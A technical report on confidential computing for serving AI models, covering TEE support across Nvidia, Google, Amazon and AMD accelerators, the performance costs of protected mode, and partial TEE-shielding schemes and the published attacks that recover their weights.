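**Hopper.** Nvidia formally released confidential computing for the H100 in February 2024 (Nvidia, 2024). A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs of a server, but the GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted and relies on access controls to keep others out (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). These gaps matter most against attackers who can open the server.

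The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode with up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Software support took time to arrive, and in its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia (2025) listed only a one-GPU mode for the B200. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, were testing eight protected B200s with encrypted links for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software have since added the B300.

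Eight GPUs may still not have enough memory for a large model. Asad and Grunseid found 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, or about 1.46 TB in an eight-GPU server. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB in the usual 16-bit format and would not fit. At 8 bits per weight it takes up 1 TB, which leaves about 460 GB for data from requests in progress.

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, removes this limit if it works as described. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The CPU is Nvidia's own and supports confidential computing, so the system doesn't depend on Intel's or AMD's TEE (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*). Even with just a B200's memory per GPU, the rack could hold more than six trillion 16-bit weights. Nvidia calls it the first TEE to span a whole rack, so its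 earlier 72-GPU racks presumably couldn't do this. The system had entered production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. These are still mostly Nvidia's own claims, and a cautious buyer would wait for outside tests.

**Google TPU.** A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs, the company's own AI chips, did not support confidential computing, but that Google might plan to add it if demand grew. The seventh-generation TPU does check its firmware at start-up and restrict debugging. Google DeepMind had recognised the need by May 2024, when it included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework.

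**AWS Trainium.** Amazon's chips also lack hardware memory encryption comparable to Nvidia's. Amazon relies instead on Nitro, a virtualisation system it designed to keep its staff out of customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon guarantees this in its service terms and that a third party has reviewed the design. Amazon also offers attestation, so customers can verify a machine before they decrypt their weights. These measures address the threat of a dishonest administrator, but they require the owner of the weights to trust Amazon's platform, whereas Nvidia's protected mode would rely on the chip.

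**AMD Instinct.** AMD's GPUs have no TEE of their own, but an AMD processor can attach a GPU to a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO. SEV-TIO authenticates the GPU and encrypts the link, which the basic bridged design leaves open. Security still depends heavily on the CPU's TEE, which researchers have successfully attacked.

### A mixed fleet is as weak as its weakest chip

Using several kinds of chip creates the same weakness as using several cloud companies, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If a model runs on both Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, protecting only the GPUs does little against a thief who can attack the TPUs instead. Elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to add chips from AMD and Broadcom.

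The remedy is to keep the most sensitive models on chips with native support, which gets harder as the fleet becomes more varied and could cost far more than encryption itself. Suppose a third of a developer's serving capacity consists of chips without a protected mode. Moving that work to the protected chips would require 50 percent more of them, even if protection didn't slow them down. The loss is smaller if the developer has enough less sensitive work to run on the unprotected chips.

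The same problem arises within Nvidia's product range. An owner worried about someone tapping the links between GPUs gains little from Blackwell's encryption as long as Hopper servers run the same model over unencrypted links.

### What protected mode takes away

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says customers can move any model into a protected environment without changing code. This is true for many programs, but Nvidia's operations guide lists many functions that return an error in protected mode. The guide covers the one-GPU mode and Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Asad and Grunseid found that the most important restrictions also apply to their Blackwell server.

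Servers in protected mode lose some functions, including multicast through NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs in a server. Multicast delivers one message to several GPUs at once, which helps them combine their partial results after each step. Software that relies on it needs another method. Asad and Grunseid had to adapt one such routine in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models.

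Pinned host memory is also unavailable in protected mode. The operating system keeps this CPU memory in place so that devices can copy data to and from it quickly while the processor does other work. Without it, data has to pass through the bounce buffer, and only about one CPU core at a time encrypts it for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers into the GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, compared with about 52 GB per second without protection. Adding threads did not help. At the protected speeds, filling a B200's memory takes roughly 20 to 50 seconds instead of four.

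The longer start matters little for a service that loads its model once and runs it for days. The slow link is a bigger problem for operators who save on GPUs by keeping some of the weights in CPU memory and copying them over when needed. Asad and Grunseid advise against this in protected mode, so some operators would have to buy more GPU memory.

Nvidia also disables its two main methods of sharing a GPU, which are splitting the chip into separate partitions and letting several programs use it together. The owner of a small model may therefore have to pay for a whole GPU and leave much of it idle.

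### Serving a model from several machines

Protected mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which large services use to move data between servers by letting a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, data goes from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU, with a slow encrypted copy at each end. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential GPU machines in the cloud, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. The network traffic also needs its own encryption, and they cite overheads of up to 90 percent for IPsec, a common standard for encrypting it.

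The slowdown depends on how much data the servers exchange. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 80 layers. If two servers split every layer between them (tensor parallelism), they have to combine results twice per layer. For a prompt of 30,000 tokens, each server would send about 79 GB in total, which takes two seconds at 40 GB per second and 26 seconds at 3 GB per second. If the first server instead runs the first 40 layers and the second runs the rest, they exchange only about 0.5 GB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds even at the lower speed. An owner whose model doesn't fit in one protected server should therefore probably put whole layers on each server.

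Many operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, whereas decode mostly waits for memory, so the two phases benefit from different settings and sometimes different hardware. The prefill machine then has to send the decode machine the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of the prompt. For the same model and prompt, the cache is about 10 GB. Sending it takes a quarter of a second at 40 GB per second, but more than three seconds at 3 GB per second, a delay users would notice before the answer starts.

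Asad and Grunseid argue that separate prefill and decode machines are harder to run in protected mode, but did not measure such a system. The figures above are also rough, because an operator could send parts of the cache while prefill is still running. Keeping both phases on the same machine avoids the transfer but gives up the efficiency that led operators to separate them.

### What the TDISP standard should restore

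The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is meant to make the bounce buffer unnecessary. The confidential virtual machine checks a device's identity and state, then admits it to the TEE and lets it access protected memory directly. Under a companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic, work that a CPU core does today.

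If both the network card and the GPU support TDISP, they could exchange data directly inside the trusted boundary. Asad and Grunseid expect this to bring back GPUDirect RDMA and fast transfers from pinned memory. It would remove most of the obstacles to running a model across several servers, but the card and its firmware would become part of the trusted computing base. TDISP does not cover NVSwitch multicast, because NVLink traffic does not travel over PCIe.

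But every part of the path has to support the standard. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them, along with suitable firmware and drivers. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary hardware, and Intel and AMD have been developing CPU support, called TDX Connect and SEV-TIO respectively. In June 2026, however, Asad and Grunseid reported that the full combination was not yet shipping for their server with recent Intel processors and B200s. An owner buying hardware now should plan capacity for the bounce buffer and treat TDISP as a possible later improvement.

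### What clouds offer and charge

Cloud customers can't always get what the hardware supports. At the time of Chrapek and colleagues' study, only Microsoft and Google offered confidential H100s for production use. The machine they rented from Microsoft had a single H100 with 94 GB of memory, enough by their estimate for a model with about 30 billion weights. Nvidia's eight-GPU mode existed by then, but customers could not use it on this type of machine. Customers who rented several of these machines would have had to connect them at 3 GB per second.

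The choice of companies has since widened. Tech Edition's list of clouds adopting Nvidia's confidential computing in June 2026 includes Microsoft, IBM, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and six others. A listed company may not offer every mode, so a customer should ask how many GPUs one confidential virtual machine can have and whether the links between those GPUs are encrypted.

Prices are harder to compare. Commercial use of Nvidia's confidential computing requires a paid enterprise licence, while development is free, under terms last changed in September (Nvidia, 2026). Each customer's order sets the fee, so the terms don't show how much protection adds to the price of a GPU. Microsoft sells its H100 machine in a confidential and an ordinary version, so a customer could find the premium by comparing quotes for the same region and contract length. The full cost of protection also includes the extra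 hardware needed to make up for any slowdown.

### Running the model on the CPU alone

An owner can avoid the accelerator's limitations by running the whole model in a TEE on the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested this with the 7, 13 and 70 billion-weight versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, on Intel servers whose processors have special circuits for multiplying matrices. They compared TDX and the older SGX with the same servers running unprotected.

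On a single processor, SGX reduced throughput by 5 to 6 percent and TDX by 6 to 11 percent. Part of TDX's loss comes from using a virtual machine, since an unprotected one lost 2 to 5 percent. The time per token rose by up to about 20 percent but stayed below 200 milliseconds, which the researchers took as human reading speed. Five other models about the size of the smallest Llama had overheads of 3 to 13 percent.

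Larger models did much worse. The version with 70 billion weights needed the memory of two processors and no longer met the 200-millisecond target. With two processors, TDX reduced performance by 12 to 24 percent, partly because the processors encrypt the data they exchange and partly because Intel's software did not follow instructions about which processor's memory to use. SGX had overheads of up to 230 percent. Better software could remove some of this overhead, but a model with hundreds of billions of weights would still be far too slow for most services.

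For small models, a CPU can be cheaper than a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues used their speed measurements and Google's prices for spare capacity to compare the CPU's cost per token with that of a confidential H100 GPU. When the 7-billion-parameter model handled one request at a time, the GPU cost up to twice as much because it spent most of its time waiting. The costs were about equal at 128 simultaneous requests. With longer prompts, the GPU becomes cheaper at fewer simultaneous requests. At four requests, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86 percent cost advantage into a 10 percent disadvantage.

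These results probably favor the CPU. Intel provided hardware and other support for the study, and spot prices can change quickly. A busy service would also group many requests together, which is when the GPU catches up. But the CPU has a security advantage over the H100 because it encrypts both its memory and the link between processors. It is a sensible choice for a small model with few users and short prompts, especially on a customer's premises, where an attacker may be able to open the machine.

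## Protecting only part of the model

Most phones, cars and desktop computers have a GPU or similar accelerator without a protected mode. Many also have a TEE on the main processor, such as Intel SGX or Arm's TrustZone, but it is slow and may have only about 128 MB of protected memory. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) found that three image-recognition models ran 37 to 76 times slower entirely inside SGX than on the same desktop computer's GPU.

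An owner can compromise by keeping a small part of the model in the TEE and running the rest on the GPU, where the device's user can read everything. Transformers suit this arrangement because most of their work is simple multiplication. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) put the products of weights and activations at about 66 percent of the computation, the attention products at 25 percent, and everything else at less than 8 percent.

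### Keeping selected layers in the TEE

The simplest design splits a model that has already been trained. The owner encrypts some layers so that only the TEE can load them and leaves the rest readable. The GPU runs the readable layers and sends its activations to the TEE when it reaches an encrypted one. The TEE computes that layer and returns the result to the GPU, or outputs the answer if it was the last layer.

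Little data passes between the TEE and the GPU. Llama 3 8B would send 4,096 activations, or 8 KB, per token at each crossing. Memory is a bigger problem, since the roughly 218 million weights in a single layer of that model take up 0.4 GB. The slowdown depends on how much of the work stays in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues cite TEEs as being about 30 times slower than GPUs, so keeping a fifth of the work in the TEE would make the model roughly seven times slower.

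Designers have disagreed about which parts to shield. Zhang and colleagues tested five published choices: the last layer, the first four layers, the 1 percent of weights with the largest values, a random fifth of the layers, and only the nonlinear functions, with the other layers scrambled. Their attacker could read the exposed part, download the public model that the owner had started from, and send the protected model queries amounting to less than 1 percent of the training examples. The researchers then measured how well the attacker's copy did the original task.

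All five designs leaked badly. Copies of the protected models were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies made from queries alone, and the figure for an unprotected model was also 4.3. In one test with 100 image categories, the copy was right 15 percent of the time when made from queries alone, 70 percent when the last layer was shielded, and 82 percent when nothing was shielded.

Fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the model, so any exposed layer contains some of what the owner wants to hide. Shielding more layers helps, but the four designs with an adjustable split had to run an average of 82 to 95 percent of the computation inside the TEE before an attacker did no better than with query access alone. That defeats the purpose of using the GPU. The share needed was also hard to predict. For one small model with its last layers shielded, it was 39 percent on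 two datasets and 100 percent on two others. Newer designs such as *SecureInfer* (Nayan and colleagues, 2025) select the sensitive parts of a language model more finely, but somebody still has to judge which parts are safe to expose.

### Scrambling the exposed weights

A second design puts all the large weight matrices on the GPU in scrambled form and keeps the key in the TEE. Suppose a layer has the weight columns (2, 1) and (3, 5). For the input (4, 1), the correct outputs are 9 and 17. The owner multiplies the first column by 10 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the GPU holds (6, 10) and (20, 10). The GPU computes 34 and 90. The TEE divides these by 2 and 10 and swaps them back to recover 9 and 17.

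Many systems also hide the activations, using a method that *From Models to Services* (2026) traces to an early system called Slalom. One layer then works as follows:

1. The TEE adds fresh random numbers R to the activations X and sends X + R to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies them by the scrambled weights W′ and returns (X + R)W′.
3. The TEE subtracts RW′, which it has in store from an earlier calculation, and undoes the scrambling.
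4. The TEE applies the nonlinear function and starts on the next layer.

For Llama 3 8B, the keys would take up only a few megabytes, but far more data would cross the boundary than in the first design. Each layer needs about four round trips, so each token would need about 128 round trips and 4.5 MB of traffic, even without the attention products.

The stored corrections, RW′, take as much arithmetic to compute as the layer itself, and the random numbers are safe only if the TEE uses them once. Each token of Llama 3 8B would use up at least 2.8 MB of corrections, which the owner has to compute and send or the TEE has to prepare while the device is idle. That might be practical for occasional queries, but not for an assistant that people use all day. Reusing the random numbers saves this work, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports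 that such reuse let an attacker recover the complete protected model, even if the TEE was perfect.

Scrambling the weights also trades speed against secrecy. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights very well. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that to remove this mask from the result, the TEE would have to multiply the activations by the whole mask, which is as much work as the original product. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is nearly 17 million multiplications per token. Undoing a separate scaling of each column takes 4,096, and removing a mask built from one pair of vectors takes about 8,000. Designers therefore chose transformations that are quick to undo, but these leave patterns in the weights.

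Reported slowdowns vary widely. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a response time 1.49 times normal, compared with 112 times for a fully shielded model. ArrowCloak, a scheme by Wang, Dong and colleagues, was 2.83 times faster than full shielding on SGX. If full shielding makes a model 50 times slower, ArrowCloak would still leave it about 18 times slower than normal. In a prototype by Zhou and colleagues, one of the 12 blocks of BERT-Base took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak. The GPU computed for only 6 of those milliseconds, so a better GPU would hardly help. Unscrambling took half the time and transfers took 42 percent. The prototype was partly written in Python, so a product would be faster.

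New attacks have continued to defeat new defences. In 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues broke five lightweight schemes. Their copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from queries alone, compared with 1.70 times for unprotected models. They proposed ArrowCloak as a fix, and it reduced their own attack to close to the query-only level. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026), Liu, Ouyang and colleagues rebuilt models protected by ArrowCloak without sending any queries. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. They also found that ArrowCloak's security argument, which relies on a well-known hard problem in cryptography, doesn't hold.

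A month later, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt models protected by LoRO, ArrowCloak and three other schemes. The copies averaged about 90 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for unprotected models and 62.5 percent for copies made using only queries. Xiong and colleagues had reported that attacks on LoRO worked no better than using queries alone.

Stronger masks make a model harder to copy, but Liu and colleagues found that the arithmetic they add offsets the arithmetic they save. On BERT, a mask that required an eighth of the arithmetic of full shielding still allowed a copy that agreed with the original 96 percent of the time. At half the arithmetic, agreement was 74 percent. It fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing between two answers, only when the TEE did as much arithmetic as it would have needed to run all the protected multiplications itself.

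Zhou and colleagues propose a new scheme that has about the same overhead as ArrowCloak and reduced the accuracy of copies to 62.2 percent on average. They tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new scheme, and they don't claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also looked good when it had been tested only against existing attacks. Averaging also obscures some leakage. On one task, the copy of a small Qwen model reached 67 percent, compared with 51 percent from queries alone.

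MOSAIC, a recent system for data centres, gives the trusted side its own GPU and uses other GPUs only as untrusted helpers. In tests for *Maverick* (2026), MOSAIC's masked weights took up about 290 GB and needed three untrusted H200s. Those GPUs took 479 milliseconds per token, so the system produced at most about two tokens per second.

Most of these attacks assume that the owner fine-tuned a public model, which the attacker uses as a guide. Attackers would have no such guide for a model trained from scratch and never published, but the tests do not measure how much harder that model would be to steal. The attack on reused random numbers needs no public model.

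### A private add-on beside a public model

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues designed after their tests, separates the private part before training begins:

1. The owner takes a public model as the base and leaves its weights unchanged.
2. The owner attaches small extra layers, called slices, that connect nearby layers of the base, and trains only these on the private data.
3. The training program repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.
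4. On the device, the TEE holds the remaining slices and computes the nonlinear functions. The GPU does the base model's multiplications on activations hidden by random numbers.

The TEE can also check the product XW that the GPU returns. It stores Ws in advance for a secret random vector s, then tests whether the returned product multiplied by s equals X(Ws). This check takes a few thousand multiplications, compared with millions for the full product.

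With TEESlice, a thief can read the base model's weights, but anybody can download those. Stolen copies of the protected models were 1.23 times as accurate as copies made only by querying the models, and with up to 30,000 queries the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two. On average, 5 percent of the computation had to stay in the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the protected models' own accuracy hardly changed.

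TEESlice ran at a tolerable speed on small image models. It processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for full shielding and 103 to 495 without protection. It was 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected model. The slices took 40 percent of the time, data transfers 36 percent and the nonlinear functions 21 percent. These speeds exclude the time needed to calculate the corrections in advance, a step TEESlice shares with the scrambling schemes.

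Zhang and colleagues tested only one language model, the fairly small BART, on three classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.5 percent accuracy, about the same as the 56.1 percent for copies made from queries alone. For large models, they only suggest combining the idea with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small matrices beside the frozen weights. The TEE would probably have enough memory for this, since a LoRA add-on of typical size (rank 16 on every weight matrix) for Llama 3 8B has about 42 million weights and takes up 84 MB. The traffic would be as heavy as with scrambled weights because the nonlinear functions stay in the TEE.

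TEESlice's main limitation is that it protects only what the owner adds to a public model. The method suits a company that has tuned an open model with its own medical or engineering data. To use it, a developer whose base model is secret would have to publish most of what it wants to protect.

### Changing the model later

An ordinary fine-tuned model can replace its predecessor as soon as it passes its tests. When only selected layers are in the TEE, a new version may leak in different places, so the owner has to repeat the attack tests to find a safe split. A scrambled model needs no retraining, but the owner must scramble the new weights and ship them all again. If the new model has different layers, engineers also have to rewrite the code that divides the work and unscrambles the results.

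TEESlice makes small updates easy because the owner can replace the add-on slices without changing the base model. But the owner can't convert a model that was fine-tuned in the usual way, and moving to a better base model means training the slices again.

Other researchers avoid splitting the model by bringing the device's own accelerator into the TEE. ASGARD does this on existing Arm chips with almost no slowdown, according to its designers' summary, reposted by Security Boulevard (2026). Memory is still a problem for language models on phones. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *TZ-LLM* that keeping the weights loaded in the TEE allows quick answers but ties up memory that other apps need.

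### Measuring what the exposed part gives away

Even a perfectly shielded model answers queries, and a thief can train a copy on the answers. A fair test of a partial scheme therefore compares three copies: one made from queries alone, with accuracy q; one made from queries and the exposed part, with accuracy c; and one made from an unprotected model, with accuracy u. The share of the thief's advantage that survives the protection is

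(c − q) / (u − q)

A result of 0 means the exposed part is worthless to the thief, and 1 means the scheme protects nothing. The table gives accuracies as multiples of q.

| Scheme and test | c | u | Surviving advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five early designs, Zhang and colleagues | 3.76 to 4.28 | 4.28 | 84 to 100% |
| TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues | 1.23 | 4.28 | 7% |
| LoRO and ArrowCloak, Zhou and colleagues | 1.45 | 1.46 | About 98% |
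| New scheme by Zhou and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.46 | About 0%, without an adapted attack |

The result depends on the attacker used in the test, who should know how the scheme works, have the public base model if there is one, and adapt the attack to the scheme. The owner should look at the result for the worst task as well as the average. If an attacker can already make a good copy using queries alone, hiding the weights achieves little.

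The largest model that Zhou and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights, and they judged copies by their scores on simple classification tasks. A general assistant can do much more, so a copy's low score is weak evidence that the assistant's weights are safe. The owner should commission an attack on the actual model before shipping it, because a later fix can't protect exposed weights that users have already copied.

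## The slowdown when one GPU serves a model

Keeping the whole model inside a protected GPU avoids the leaks of partial schemes but reduces speed. Published throughput losses for a single GPU range from less than 1 percent to more than 50 percent. Protected mode slows communication between the CPU and the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic, so the loss depends mostly on how often the serving software makes the two chips communicate.

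### Why arithmetic stays fast and communication does not

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed in protected mode. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7,038 milliseconds instead of 7,029. The GPU protects its memory by blocking outside access rather than encrypting the contents, so it has nothing to decrypt before each calculation. Chrapek and colleagues had expected Blackwell GPUs to encrypt their memory and slow down as a result. Yin and Wang found no such effect on multiplication, although a separate memory test ran 9 percent slower.

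Copies between the CPU and the GPU are much slower because they go through the encrypted bounce buffer. Encryption speed limits large copies. For copies of up to 64 KB, size hardly matters, and Asad and Grunseid measured a fixed delay of 3 to 6 microseconds to set up the encryption. Once the model is loaded, a text-generation service makes mostly small copies, since only a few kilobytes per token cross the link.

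In protected mode, requesting pinned memory, normally the faster option, makes copies slower than using ordinary memory. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that pinned-memory copies to a protected B300 ran at 4 to 11 GB per second. Protection slowed copies from ordinary memory only from 19.2 to 15 GB per second. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in protected mode for its customers.

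Starting work on the GPU takes longer too. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, such as a matrix multiplication, and the CPU starts each one with an instruction called a kernel submission. Normally the CPU writes the instruction into memory and the GPU fetches it from there, but in protected mode the instruction has to cross an encrypted channel to a control processor on the GPU. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer in protected mode.

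The difference is smaller on the older Hopper GPUs. Verma and Drean found that a submission took about twice as long in protected mode on an H200, but 3.5 times as long on a B300. They could not explain why, since most of the added time came from preparation before the encryption, not the encryption itself.

Attestation adds almost nothing to the slowdown, because the machine normally performs it once, at start-up. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting the CPU and GPU together took an average of 1.2 seconds, excluding network delays.

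### One decode step, worked through

In each decode step, the GPU produces one token for every request in the batch, the group of requests it handles together. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with nine billion weights on one B200, using vLLM, an open-source serving program, and a batch of eight. Without protection, the GPU produced 1,772 tokens per second, so each step took 8/1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. With protection, it produced 1,179 tokens per second, and each step took 6.79 milliseconds.

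Protection therefore added 2.28 milliseconds per step. At 12 microseconds each, about 190 submissions would account for this, close to the 185 or so that Asad and Grunseid give for a vLLM step. If t is the normal length of a step and d is the added time, then

throughput loss = d / (t + d)

which here is 2.28/6.79, or 34 percent. A larger batch lengthens the step but needs few extra submissions. If the normal step took 15 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds would cause a loss of only 13 percent. A faster GPU has the opposite effect, because it shortens t while d stays about the same.

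The usual way to reduce submissions is a CUDA graph. The software records a fixed sequence of kernels once, and the CPU can then start the whole sequence with a single submission. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitates a decode step with 181 submissions and contains no serving software:

| Method | Unprotected step | Protected step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate submissions | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
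| Whole step as one CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The graph removes nearly all of the penalty. Without it, the added 3.7 milliseconds come to about 20 microseconds per submission, so assuming 12 microseconds per submission can underestimate the loss. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per submission on a server set up for eight protected GPUs.

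Real serving programs rarely record the whole step. The vLLM run above used graphs, but vLLM split them at every attention layer, which left the 185 submissions. With graphs switched off, throughput was 246 tokens per second without protection and 127 with it, a loss of 48 percent.

Submissions may not have caused the whole delay, despite the close match between 190 and 185. Asad and Grunseid also cite this vLLM result as an example of a different problem, in which copies hold up the serving program. Yin and Wang traced a vLLM slowdown on a B300 to such copies. In their test, 1,138 calls that reserve memory and copy a little data accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The two teams used different models and GPUs, so both explanations could be right. In either case, the delay comes from the number of crossings, not the amount of data. Encryption took up only 0.5 percent of the CPU's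 time in Asad and Grunseid's run.

### When a small copy holds up the next step

After each step, the serving program has to copy the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU to send them to users and check which answers are complete. Normally it starts this copy and prepares the next step without waiting for the copy to finish. This overlap matters most on fast GPUs. According to vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell*, the CPU often struggles to supply a Blackwell GPU with work quickly enough, so vLLM's developers added a form of overlap called asynchronous scheduling.

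In protected mode, the copy command doesn't return until the copy is complete. Even when the data is only a few bytes, the program can't prepare the next step while it waits, so the GPU runs out of work. Running several copies in parallel doesn't help. When Yin and Wang issued 32-byte copies through 16 parallel queues, each took about 39 microseconds, compared with 40 through a single queue.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba with eight billion weights, using the standard version of SGLang. Throughput fell by 34 percent with 16 simultaneous requests, 35 percent with 32, and 39 percent with 64. The loss grew with batch size because the unprotected system gains more from the overlap that the protected one has lost.

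With 64 requests, the GPU was busy 74 percent of the time without protection and 57 percent with it, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. But it also produced far fewer tokens, so by Asad and Grunseid's figures it used about 0.080 joules per token instead of 0.062, or 29 percent more. Their conclusion that protection doesn't increase energy use holds for power draw but not for energy per token.

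The remedy is to give the copy to a separate worker thread, which can wait while the main part of the program prepares the next step. Asad and Grunseid tested a modified SGLang with this change and two others. Their version no longer requests pinned memory, and it uses a different clock to choose between kernels. Serving software often times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, but Nvidia restricts the usual timer in protected mode because precise timings can leak secrets. With a faulty timer, the software may choose a slow kernel.

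With these changes, the loss was under 1 percent at every load from 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the worst was 6.5 percent, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024. These figures are not quite comparable with the earlier 39 percent, because Asad and Grunseid measured them on a compressed 72-billion-weight model, whose longer steps would hide more of the delay even without the changes. They also report that the worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds on one GPU. They don't name the model, but 5.63 milliseconds is close to the 5.48 that Qwen3-8B took without protection, so the worker thread probably works for small models too.

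Yin and Wang both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in showing that protection causes little slowdown, but other teams have found the same problem and similar remedies. In their tests on a B300, asynchronous scheduling saved vLLM about 3 milliseconds per step without protection but added about 4 milliseconds with it. Switching it off, which takes one setting, recovered 57 percent of the lost throughput. A worker thread recovered up to 92 percent under heavy load, but Yin and Wang had to return the hardware before they could repeat that run. On an H200, asynchronous scheduling neither helped nor harmed the protected system.

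Some models must finish each step before the software can prepare the next, so they have no overlap between the two to lose. Asad and Grunseid tested one such model, a 120-billion-weight model from Nvidia. It slowed by only 1.7 to 2.8 percent, even without the modified software. A buyer should not expect the same result from an ordinary transformer.

### Putting the published figures on one scale

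Researchers report the slowdown in at least three ways. One is the throughput loss p, measured against the unprotected speed. Some studies instead divide the difference by the protected speed, which gives a larger number, g. Others report x, the increase in the time per token. If the number of simultaneous requests stays the same, both convert to a loss in the same way:

p = g / (1 + g)  or  p = x / (1 + x)

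Verma and Drean found that protection increased the time between tokens by about 1 percent with serving software adapted to protected mode. With vLLM, which they classed as unadapted, the increase was about 30 percent under heavy load and more than 100 percent under light load. Throughput is inversely proportional to the time per token, so these increases correspond to throughput losses of about 1, 23 and more than 50 percent.

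*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the oldest figure compared here, a loss below 7 percent for most typical queries. On an H100 handling one request at a time, protection added about 0.6 milliseconds per token to a model with 8 billion weights and 0.7 to one with 14 billion. The similarity of these delays is consistent with a fixed delay per step. On an H200, the loss for the 8-billion-weight model was almost 9 percent.

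The result for a 70-billion-weight model is less useful. There was practically no slowdown on the H100, but the model produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. The GPU could have read the compressed weights in about 9 milliseconds, so the software was very slow, and an added delay of less than a millisecond would have been too small to notice. The result is therefore weak evidence that large models lose no speed when they run efficiently.

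In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found losses of 4.4 to 7.5 percent when running Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on an H100. The loss shrank as they increased the batch size or the prompt length. They rented the protected and unprotected GPUs from Microsoft as two different machine types, so part of the difference could come from the machines.

Hazy Research also used a Microsoft H100 and found that model size had a much stronger effect. With batches of 4 to 16, the slowdown was about 28.5 percent for a model with 3 billion weights and 4.6 percent for one with 8 billion. A model with 32 billion weights lost only 0.3 percent of its throughput on average. Unlike in Chrapek and colleagues' results, the slowdown grew again with batches of 32 or more. Copies that block the serving program could explain the increase, but Hazy Research did not establish the cause.

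*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that protection cut Mistral 7B's output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15 percent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 994 to 820, a loss of 17 percent. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the protected speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla, and rented their H100 from Google.

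They treat Qwen as the larger model and suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity. Qwen has 30 billion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than Mistral, so a fixed delay slows it by a larger percentage. Yin and Wang saw the same pattern on a B300, where two ordinary models lost 13 and 14 percent and two mixture-of-experts models lost 25 and 28 percent.

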